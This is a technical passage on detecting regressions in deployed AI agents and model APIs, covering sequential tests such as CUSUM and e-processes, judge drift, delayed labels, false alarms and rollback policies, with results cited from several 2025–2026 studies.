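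A cheaper test uses log probabilities, which some interfaces return with each answer. They show how much probability the model gave each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token of output and compare its average log probabilities over time. The values vary a little between identical requests, but the averages still reveal a change as small as one step of further training. The researchers estimate that their method costs a thousandth as much as existing ones.

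Many interfaces don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for these interfaces that needs only the model's answers. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the answer. At temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, a model usually gives the same first token every time. With a border input, rounding errors and other small irregularities on the server decide between the tied tokens, so the first token varies across repeated requests. Even a tiny change in the model's parameters can break the tie, after which only one of the tokens appears.

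If there is a tie for the model's first choice, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small parameter change in almost any direction grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Without a tie, the ratio falls to zero because a small change doesn't alter the first choice.

The method first sends many random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. At every later check, it requests three new answers to each prompt and compares them with the reference. The simplest test reports a change if any token appears in one set of answers and not in the other. With k equally likely tokens, n₁ reference answers and n₂ new ones, its chance of a false alarm is at most

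k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂.

For two tied tokens, 50 reference answers and three new ones, this is 25%, because an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row that often. One prompt is therefore not enough. If the answers are independent, the probability that this happens on all five prompts at once is about 0.1%. Chauvin and colleagues average the differences over the prompts. In their field study, they counted a change only if the average stayed on one side of a limit for at least four days and then on the other side for at least four days.

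The method was tested on nine models with up to 9 billion parameters, which were altered by further training, deleting parameters or adding noise. It gave a randomly chosen altered model a higher score than an unaltered one about 90% of the time, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only answers reached 61% at that cost and 88% at $67 a year.

In the field study, researchers checked 53 commercial endpoints (a model as served by one provider) every day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about one per endpoint every five months. A provider's public changelog confirms one of them, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model began going to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Nobody has confirmed what caused most of the others. The method also doesn't work on every endpoint. In a larger survey of 131 endpoints, the researchers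 found border inputs for 78%, in some cases only by paying for extra reasoning tokens. Two endpoints hid the reasoning where the first token would have appeared.

### Why a detected change is not yet a regression

The null hypothesis of these tests is that the model is exactly the same as before, while the monitor's is that the agent fails at most 10% of its tasks. One step of further training can break a tie without noticeably changing the failure rate, and a new model that breaks all the ties may well be better. An owner who withdrew the agent after every detected change would mostly be reacting to harmless updates.

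A detected change gives the owner a date for the reset. The owner can bet on that date or add a head start, just as for an announced update. The new test can even start from the first unusual answer, before the change is confirmed, as long as the owner chooses the date using only the test requests. If the owner also used the time when the agent's failures began, the test would start with failures selected in hindsight, and the limit on false alarms would no longer hold.

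Finding no change is weaker evidence than finding one. The test requests go straight to the model, so they don't reveal a change in the agent's own prompts or tools. They can also miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a daily check with 15 requests would have had only about an 11% chance of any going to a wrong server. A monitor of the agent's results therefore has to keep running even when the model appears unchanged.

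### When some notices fail to arrive

Zhou and colleagues used their agent memories to measure how much notices and a detector each contribute. In one setup, the system discarded a stored answer only when a notice announced an edit to the underlying facts. In the other, it also ran a CUSUM on checked results to catch unannounced edits. The table shows outdated answers per 10,000 queries.

| Share of edits announced | Notices alone | Notices and CUSUM |
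|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 | 13 |
| 50% | 325 | 28 |
| None | 810 | 66 |

The CUSUM without notices let through about half as many outdated answers as notices that covered 80% of the edits. Announcing half the edits still cut the combined system's outdated answers by more than half, and announcing all of them eliminated outdated answers. But on the model the researchers examined most closely, overall accuracy was almost the same with complete notices (64.8%) as with a detector and no notices (65.0%).

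Reacting too strongly to a notice can do harm. In a second experiment, which used facts from the real history of the database Wikidata, a year's edits typically changed only 3.3% of the answers to a type of question. Discarding the stored answers at every notice reduced accuracy by 1.9 percentage points compared with only restarting their tests, because most of the discarded answers were still right. Discarding answers corresponds to suspending each new version of an agent, and these results favour restarting the test instead unless the change is large.

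The owner can also guarantee less when notices are missing. With complete notices, Zhou and colleagues' method can limit the chance of certifying a bad stored answer in every period between edits. Without them, the limit applies only to certificates based on results collected after the latest edit, and an undetected edit can leave older results in the calculation.

### Providers that were good when the owner chose them

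Owners who use open-weight models, whose parameters are public, can often choose among several companies that serve the same model. *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these services can differ greatly in quality and that price doesn't predict which are good. One provider's version of Llama 3.3 70B did nearly as well as others on knowledge questions but very badly on problems requiring several steps of reasoning. The researchers measured again after 13 and 43 days. The cheapest adequate provider had changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases by the first date and in 2 of 18 between the two dates, usually because a service had become available or unavailable and occasionally because its quality had fallen.

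The FACET system approves a provider separately for each type of task. Until a provider has enough good results, a trusted and usually more expensive one handles the work. After approval, the system monitors the provider's results with a CUSUM and can withdraw approval if they get worse. This requires no notice of changes to the provider's servers. The CUSUM compares the accuracy measured at approval with an alternative at least ten points lower, and raises an alarm when the log-evidence reaches ln 100, or about 4.6.

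He and colleagues compared FACET with scheduled checks in simulations built from recorded answers. When all providers were checked every 400 queries, 14.3% of queries went to providers below the required quality. Checking every 100 queries reduced this to 3.7% but cost $1,740 in test requests, while FACET stayed below 1% and spent less than $30 on them. FACET differs from scheduled checks in both its approval stage and its continuous monitoring of every result, so they also tested scheduled checks with the monitoring added. For providers that were good at first and later got worse, the share fell to between 0.3% and 0.5%, about the same as FACET's. The protection against later decline therefore came from the monitoring, and the approval stage mattered for providers that were bad from the start.

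This CUSUM's weak point is its baseline, which is estimated from between 12 and 200 results. Suppose a provider's true failure rate is 10%. With a correct baseline and an alternative of 20%, the CUSUM at this threshold raises a false alarm after about 3,700 tasks on average. If the results at approval happen to show a 5% failure rate, the CUSUM tests for a rise to 15%, drifts upwards even though the provider hasn't changed, and raises a false alarm after roughly 150 tasks. Approval makes such underestimates more likely because it selects providers whose recent results looked good. The owner can avoid this problem by setting a limit on the failure rate independently of those results.

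The researchers also ran FACET on real providers for 36 hours and 538 queries. It wrongly withdrew some approvals because of small samples, so the researchers raised the minimum to 20 results and required a confidence interval to support each withdrawal. No provider's quality collapsed during the run, so the only evidence that the CUSUM catches declines still comes from simulations.

### Systems that never stop changing

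Some systems change too often for any version to have a test of its own. In test-time adaptation, a classifier adjusts its parameters after every batch of new inputs, without seeing the correct answers. This can keep it accurate when the inputs change, but it can also ruin the model, sometimes to the point of near-zero accuracy, without any visible error. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, therefore test the whole series of models at once. If model p_k handles batch k with an expected loss of R_k(p_k), their null hypothesis is that the running average

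(1/t) × [R₁(p₁) + … + R_t(p_t)]

never exceeds the original model's loss by more than a chosen tolerance. The monitor computes a confidence sequence for this average and raises an alarm when its lower end rises above the upper confidence limit for the original loss plus the tolerance. The comparison always goes back to the original model, so a long series of small losses can't move the standard.

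Correct answers are rarely available in this setting, so another version of the method uses the model's uncertainty in place of its errors. It counts how often uncertainty exceeds a limit, and recalibrates the limit for each new model on the original labelled data. The guarantee requires that uncertainty on correct answers doesn't exceed the limit much more often than it did originally. Confident errors don't violate this condition, but they also don't count towards an alarm, so a model that becomes confidently wrong as it adapts could escape detection.

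Even with perfect labels, the average doesn't describe any single version. Good results from earlier versions delay an alarm about a bad one, and bad results can count against later versions that are good. Suppose the baseline failure rate is the usual 10%, with a tolerance of two percentage points, and the versions fail 20% of the first 1,000 tasks and 10% after that. The average stays above the 12% limit for the next 4,000 tasks, although every version in that period is acceptable.

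Schirmer and colleagues designed the test to show when a model should go offline for retraining, a decision for which the record of the whole series is relevant. That record is a poor guide to whether the current version is safe to use or which earlier one to restore. A detector that starts a new test at every task is better for these decisions, because its alarm means that some recent stretch of versions has failed too often. The start of the test that has gained the most money shows roughly when that stretch began.

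A version that handles only one batch produces too few results for the owner to judge it separately. The owner would have to save a copy, stop it from adapting and run it on more tasks. At a 20% failure rate, a new test would need about 67 tasks.

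## Keeping false alarms at the stated rate, and acting on an alarm

The earlier sections' limits on false alarms hold only if an unchanged agent's chance of failure, given all its earlier results, stays at or below the baseline. The scores must also be correct and come from a fair sample of the tasks. Data from real agents often break one of these conditions. The monitor may then raise alarms about an agent that hasn't changed, or miss a regression, and users can't tell from its statistic alone that a condition has been broken.

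### Results that depend on one another

Suppose a coding agent splits each request into five tasks in the same repository, and a broken build makes all five fail together. A healthy agent still fails 10% of its tasks, but one failed request now multiplies the evidence by 2⁵ = 32. If the first request after a reset fails, that alone pushes the plain e-process past its threshold of 20. This healthy agent has a more than 40% chance of ever setting off the alarm, instead of at most 5%.

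Retries can do even more damage. If the software tries each failing task five times without success and logs every attempt, a 10% failure rate among tasks becomes 36% among log entries. Recording one result per task, regardless of the number of attempts, prevents this.

The owner can treat a cluster of tasks that share a customer or a repository as one observation. The betting formula accepts any loss between 0 and 1, so x can be the share of the cluster's tasks that failed. If all five tasks from one request fail, they count as a single loss of 1. The guarantee requires only that the expected share of failures in a cluster, given the earlier clusters, is at most 10%. If a customer's problems last for several days, the cluster has to cover all of those days.

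Clustering slows detection. With five tasks per customer and a correlation of 0.3 between their results, detecting a regression to 20% with well-chosen bets takes about 28 customers, or 140 tasks, compared with 67 tasks if the results were independent. Detection takes longer because a customer's fifth result adds little to the first four.

An owner can check for dependence by computing the failure rate among tasks that directly follow a failure for the same customer. If that rate is 30% while the overall rate is 10%, the results need clustering. An alarm based on failures from only two or three customers also suggests dependence, although a real fault can affect that few customers too.

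### A harder task mix that looks like a regression

In the earlier example, an agent failed 5% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and a harder mix of tasks alone raised its failure rate from 10% to 20%. Suppose the mix changes on the day of a harmless update. After 20 failures in 100 tasks, the e-process is at 85, well above its threshold. The timing of the alarm suggests that the update caused the extra failures, but rolling it back would not reduce them.

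Stratification means judging each type of task against its own baseline. The e-process is still multiplied by 1 + λ(x − p) after each task, but p and λ now depend on the task's type. This is valid because the owner knows the type before seeing the result. In the table, the pooled test uses the usual bets against 10%, and the stratified test uses bets suited to a doubling of each type's failure rate.

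| What happened | Easy tasks failed | Hard tasks failed | Pooled evidence | Stratified evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder mix, same agent | 2 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 85 | about 0.00001 |
| Usual mix, both failure rates doubled | 8 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 85 | about 240 |
| Only easy tasks, failure rate doubled | 10 of 100 | none | 0.03 | 8 |

The pooled test cannot distinguish the first two cases. In the third, the agent has become worse but the pooled evidence falls, while the stratified evidence is on course to reach 20 after about 145 tasks.

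Separate tests for each type can also find a regression that affects only one of them. In *Who Drifted*, separate tests for each topic detected a mild decline confined to one topic at all three sampling rates, while a test that pooled all topics never detected it. With ten types and one e-process for each, the owner can raise the alarm when any e-process reaches 200. This keeps the overall false-alarm limit at 5% and adds about 52 tasks of the affected type to the delay in detecting a rise from 10% to 20%.

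The task types must not depend on how the agent behaves. If "hard" means that the agent took more than 50 steps, an update that makes it take unnecessary steps will move easy tasks into the hard group, where more failures are acceptable. Baselines that come from past results also contain errors, so *Who Drifted* allows a margin of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stratification, like the earlier adjustment for a changed mix, fails if the tasks have become harder within each type.

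### When the judge changes too

If a new version of the judge marks one good result in nine as a failure, the measured failure rate rises from 10% to 20% even though the agent hasn't changed. A more lenient judge can hide a real regression.

The remedy is a frozen set of anchors, which are agent results that people have already scored. Suppose the owner keeps 200 anchors, of which 180 are good. The stricter judge would reject about 20 good anchors that the previous judge accepted. A change in the agent can't affect these scores because the anchors are fixed.

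*Who Drifted*, by Yitao Li, turns this into a continuous test. At regular intervals the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor, and a second e-process tests whether the gap between the judge's score and the human score has moved in either direction. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of items afterwards, the method attributes the change to the judge. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, it attributes the change to the system.

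Li tested the method on two real changes to a judge. It correctly identified an unannounced change of the judge's model in all 60 runs. The second change, a stricter scoring prompt, also distorted the main monitor, and the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs when it waited up to 300 items. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the same prompt shifted scores further, and the method made the correct attribution in all 240 runs. A classical detector tuned to the same false-alarm limit caught a change towards leniency only 8% of the time.

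The anchor test has to detect a change in the judge before the distorted scores set off an alarm in the main monitor. For an agent that handles 30 tasks a day, waiting for 300 items would take ten days. Its owner can instead rescore the whole anchor set as soon as an alarm occurs. If the judge and the agent have both changed, the method is designed to attribute the alarm to the judge. The owner then has to rescore the agent's recent results with the old judge or have people score them.

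The choice of anchors matters because failures are rare. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a natural sample of 100 results contains 95 routine cases, 3 borderline ones and 2 defects. If the judge misses one defect, its measured detection rate drops by 50 percentage points. With 40 examples of each kind, one missed defect lowers the rate by 2.5 points, but the owner has to weight each kind by its natural frequency to estimate the judge's overall error.

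*PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with people when users or policies change and new kinds of cases arrive. The judge's scores on frozen anchors won't reveal this, because the anchors contain none of the new cases. The owner also needs a small, regular sample of human scores on current work. Rewriting the judge's prompt to handle the new cases can make it worse on cases it used to score correctly, which the frozen anchors would reveal.

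### Labels that arrive late or only for some tasks

People often discover an agent's mistakes only later, when a customer complains or an accountant checks the books. Suppose customers report failures within a day, but a task counts as a success only after 14 days without a complaint. At 30 tasks a day, an agent that has not regressed will have about six reported failures and no confirmed successes in the first two days after an update. An e-process that uses results as they arrive passes the alarm threshold of 20 at the fifth failure, so almost every update causes a false alarm.

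To avoid this, the owner should wait the same 14 days before scoring any task, and assign each result to the version that did the task. If the monitor restarts on the day of the update but assigns results to versions by arrival date, the next 420 results all come from the old version. By the earlier arithmetic, that adds about 350 tasks, or nearly 12 days, to the detection delay.

After a regression to 20%, the owner waits 14 days for the first label and about two more for the 67 results the test needs. The agent causes about 49 extra failures in those 16 days, about 42 of them during the wait for the first label. A faster detector could prevent only a few of these failures, so the owner gains more from checking a random sample of tasks immediately.

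Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, used 590,540 card transactions with known outcomes to examine what an owner can learn while waiting for labels. The paper lists seven substitutes for labels and tests three: shifts in the model's scores, shifts in its inputs, and its uncertainty. Together they detected every simulated change that altered the inputs, but none that altered only the correct answers.

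This is a serious limitation for agents, because a bad update can leave customers' tasks unchanged, and monitoring the tasks will not reveal it. Complaints, human corrections and disagreement between two versions are more useful signals, although each can change for other reasons. Solozobov also warns that early labels may not be representative, since obvious fraud is detected sooner than subtle fraud.

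Solozobov combines the amount, age, reliability and representativeness of the evidence into a score between 0 and 1. At day 60, the score was 0.418 without any simulated change and 0.242 when the correct answers changed. Solozobov chose the weights, so these figures apply to one configuration and are not a general rule for when to stop trusting a monitor.

When labels exist for only some tasks, a judge can fill the gaps without having to be right. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the failure rate as

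(η/N) Σ s_j + (1/n) Σ (x_i − η s_i).

The first sum covers N unlabelled tasks, where s_j is the judge's score. The second covers n labelled tasks and corrects the judge's average error by comparing its score s_i with the true result x_i. The weight η sets how much the judge's scores affect the estimate, and the owner must choose it before seeing the current results. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the labelled tasks are a random sample.

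With the best η, the variance is (σ²/n)(1 − r²N/(n + N)), where σ² is the variance of the true results and r is their correlation with the judge's scores. If the agent fails 20% of its tasks, and the judge catches 80% of the failures but also flags 5% of the successes, r is 0.75. With 15 unlabelled tasks for every labelled one, the variance then falls by about half, so the owner needs about half as many labels for the same precision.

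The measured gains were smaller. In the main language-model experiment, the monitor received one true label and 15 judged answers at each step, and the questions became harder from step 200. The average failure rate since the start passed its limit at step 280. A monitor using only true labels raised the alarm at about step 530, and the prediction-powered monitor raised it at about step 500. Stronger judges helped more. With GPT-4.1 and an adaptive η, the alarm came at about step 450. In a test on images with growing noise, the alarm came at about step 800 with true labels alone and at about step 760 with the prediction-powered monitor, while a method without any labels never raised one.

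Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most of these tests, far more than the 5% used here. Their monitor also averages over all the data since the start, so part of its delay comes from the weight of earlier data.

### A monitor that never stopped raising alarms

The largest documented failure of such a guarantee comes from forecasting. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used the three forecasting models and five data streams described earlier, again with a component that continually corrects the forecasts. A monitor ranked each standardised forecast error among the last 250 and bet that new errors would be unusually large. It raised an alarm when its wealth reached 20, then restarted.

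Han and Qu ran the monitor on the original data, without adding any faults, in three configurations of 45 runs each. All 135 runs raised at least one alarm, although a valid test at the 5% level would raise one in about 7. The number of alarms per run ranged from 18 to 1,340. The original data may contain real changes, so these counts alone do not prove the alarms were false.

Two controls helped locate the cause. The same software raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on independent artificial scores, so the problem was not in its code. When the researchers ran the whole system on artificial data in which nothing changed, all 60 runs raised alarms, because the system's own learning had made the errors depend on one another.

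Replacing the detector didn't help. Han and Qu ran a CUSUM and a Shiryaev–Roberts detector on the same rank values with thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and both raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold. At a threshold of 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts detector raised a median of 320 alarms per run, compared with the one to five that valid scores would have produced. Both detectors rely on the same assumption about the scores, and raising the threshold doesn't make that assumption true.

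The follow-up by Han and colleagues identified two sources of dependence. In the artificial data, it came from a noise estimate that was still settling. All 60 runs raised alarms when the system learned this estimate as it ran, but only 1 to 3 did when the estimate stayed fixed. On the real data, all 45 runs raised alarms either way.

The other source was the overlap between successive forecasts, which shared 95 of the 96 values used to score them. In a simulation where the correct model was known, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 to 58 or 59, out of 60. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee. An agent's owner would create the same problem by computing a 100-task moving average after every task and treating each average as a new result.

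The alarms did harm because the system reacted to them automatically. Each alarm made the correcting component adapt faster for 50 steps and partly reset its estimate of its own uncertainty. During a volatile period in the weather data, new alarms came every 5 to 10 steps, before the reaction to the previous one had ended. During the worst event, one model's error reached about 115,500, compared with 9,800 without the monitor. Its average error over the whole run rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. With the other two models, the forecasts diverged so far that the researchers' safeguard stopped all six runs.

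In separate tests, the partial reset alone reproduced all six breakdowns, while faster adaptation alone caused none in nine runs. The breakdowns also occurred only when the system received the true values immediately. With a realistic delay of 96 steps there were none, but average errors were still about 1.4 to 2.4 times as high as without the monitor.

The useful part of the system was a simple rule that limited the influence of extreme errors. When the researchers corrupted 5% of the values with isolated spikes, the error on one temperature stream rose by 332% without protection and by 15% with the rule. This rule needs no guarantee about false alarms. Han and Qu therefore recommend testing each part separately, because otherwise people might credit the sequential test with a benefit that came from another part.

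### Running the monitor on unchanged data

Han and Qu advise developers to report the number of alarms on clean data with every claim of a guaranteed false-alarm rate. They also recommend running the exact software used in deployment on data known to be unchanged, for as long as it will run in practice. For an agent, the best such data are results from a period when the agent's version and the judge did not change and the mix of tasks was stable.

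The owner can cut this record into stretches and restart the monitor at the start of each. At the 5% level, at most about three of 60 independent stretches should have an alarm on average. Seven or more would have one only about 3% of the time if the monitor worked as intended. Even with no alarms in 60 stretches, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm probability is 4.9%, and with one alarm it is nearly 8%.

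For this test, the baseline should match the failure rate in the record. If the old version failed 4% of its tasks, a monitor with a 10% baseline would raise no alarm even if the results were strongly dependent. The owner would discover the problem only when a later version failed close to 10% of the time.

If the test raises too many false alarms, running it again with the same results in random order helps to find the cause. Shuffling breaks any links between neighbouring results but leaves the overall failure rate unchanged. If the excess alarms disappear, the results are dependent or the failure rate drifted during the period. If they remain, the baseline or the software is probably wrong.

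Standard tests for correlation are no substitute for measuring false alarms directly, because some dependence is harmless to a particular monitor. In the follow-up by Han and colleagues, one variant raised alarms in only 2 of 60 runs, although a common correlation test found dependence in 58.

### Confirming an alarm

The results that set off an alarm are a biased sample, because the alarm came when they looked especially bad. Their failure rate overstates the size of the regression. To confirm the regression, the owner should start a new test with the first task after the alarm, because reusing the earlier results can't confirm it.

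Confirming an alarm need not take long. In the earlier example where 2 of 20 updates had been bad, an alarm at a threshold of 20 meant a 69% probability of a regression. If fresh results multiply the evidence by 5, the probability rises to 92%. Gathering those results takes about 36 tasks when the regression is real, and an unchanged agent has at most a one-in-five chance of producing the same increase. At $5 per task, as before, the 36 tasks cost about $180, compared with $1,000 for acting on a false alarm. If a single failure could cause serious harm, the owner should restrict the agent first and confirm afterwards.

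Four checks during this time help to separate a regression from the faults described above.

| Check | Regression | Harder task mix | Changed judge | Dependent results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate within each task type | Higher | Unchanged | Higher | Higher for a few customers |
| Judge's scores on the anchors | Unchanged | Unchanged | Different | Unchanged |
| Old version on the same new tasks | Fails less often | Fails equally often | Fails equally often | Fails equally often |
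| Customers with failures | Usually many | Many | Many | Few |

The third check is the most informative and requires only that the old version is still available. Even if it indicates a regression, the model may not be the cause. Jarmak reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioners' records on coding agents and found that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. The owner should therefore compare tools, servers and stored memory as well as models.

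If the owner can find which slice of the work got worse, they can respond more narrowly, such as by returning only one type of task to the old version. But the worst slice often looks bad by chance. If a healthy agent's results are split into 20 slices of 20 tasks each, there is a 59% chance that at least one slice shows a failure rate of 25% or more. The owner can use the results from before the alarm to pick the slice that may have gotten worse, and later results to check whether it did.

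### Rolling back, holding or carrying on

A rollback restores the previous version. During a hold, the owner keeps the current version, stops further updates and has people watch it more closely. A hold is better when the judge's accuracy is in doubt or too few labels have arrived, because a rollback would then rest on unreliable evidence.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic procedure for making these choices for classifiers whose data change over time. It retrains the model only if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the relevant labels have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Otherwise it alerts a person and keeps the current model. A retrained model first receives 20% of the traffic and then all of it. The procedure rolls it back if it does worse than the old model or if the input data look corrupted.

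The researchers compared this procedure with six others on 13 data streams, scoring each by its correct predictions minus a penalty for each action. They expected it to score best in general, but it did not. When the penalty for retraining equaled that for one wrong prediction, policies that retrained on a schedule or after every alarm had the best scores on every stream. The cautious procedure beat both of these policies and doing nothing on only four streams, and only when the penalty for retraining was at least about 40 to 240 times that for a wrong prediction, depending on the stream.

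At the low retraining cost, removing the trial stage improved the score on 11 of 13 streams, even though it also made rollbacks impossible, because the trials had rejected many models that would have helped. When the researchers subtly corrupted the inputs on a stream of about 539,000 predictions, the full procedure finished about 26,000 points behind the policy that retrained after every alarm, although in 22 of 30 runs it made a rollback for poor quality after the corruption began. Its clearest benefit was that it retrained less before the first simulated change, between an eighth and a third as often as that policy.

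These results probably understate the value of rollbacks for agents. In most of the streams the data had changed, so a rollback restored a model that was already out of date. After a bad update to an agent, the tasks may be the same and the old version may work as well as before. The experiments also covered only classifiers on tabular data, with simulated traffic splitting. The warning about rejecting good models still applies, since an owner who demands clear proof of improvement will discard many useful updates.

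How long a hold lasts should depend on its cause. Sadeghian and colleagues end a hold for corrupted data as soon as 200 consecutive inputs look normal. After a rollback for poor quality, retraining has to wait for a fixed period unless accuracy falls very sharply. This rule made no difference on the stream designed to test it. The researchers then built a second stream, on which a fixed waiting period blocked retraining through a real change in all 30 runs. The rule ended the hold in time and raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. Because they built the second stream to bring out this effect, the result shows only that the rule can help. An agent's owner could similarly end a hold caused by a faulty judge once the judge agrees with the anchors again.

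Any automatic response also needs a limit on the damage it can do when the alarm is wrong. Han and Qu found no such limit in the methods they reviewed. A simple limit is to allow one automatic rollback per update and leave any further step to a person. Sadeghian and colleagues also warn that an automatic rollback can silently bring back faults the update was meant to fix.

### Whether old evidence counts again after a rollback

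If the owner rolls back to the old version, its earlier results in principle apply again, provided the owner restores the whole version, including the harness, and not only the model. The judge and the mix of tasks must also be unchanged, or the owner must correct for the differences. The failed version may have left wrong notes in the agent's memory or faulty code in a repository, and the restored version will now work with them.

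If these conditions hold, the owner can reuse the old failure rate, the baselines for each task type and any threshold fitted to the old results. The plain e-process should still restart at 1, because a rollback doesn't remove the deficit left by earlier good results.

Sadeghian and colleagues make a similar division. Their procedure resets the detector after a rollback because results from the failed model have contaminated it. The procedure can still measure the restored model's accuracy from earlier results, excluding those from the trial periods, when both models were handling traffic.

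A CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts statistic can resume from the value it had just before the update, as long as no results from the failed version have entered it. This preserves any evidence already accumulated against the old version. Time under the failed version then doesn't count towards the average run length.

The owner should also check whether the rollback worked, using the earlier test that certifies a failure rate below 20%. If the rate is back at 10%, the test takes about 82 tasks. If the agent keeps failing 20% of the time, something other than the update is at fault, or the rollback was incomplete. The failure rate will also be 10% after a false alarm, so a 10% rate after the rollback doesn't prove that the update was bad. To find out, the owner has to compare both versions on the same tasks.

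A repaired update counts as a new version with its own statistic. Because the previous version failed, the owner has reason to expect trouble and can give the new statistic a larger head start than usual.
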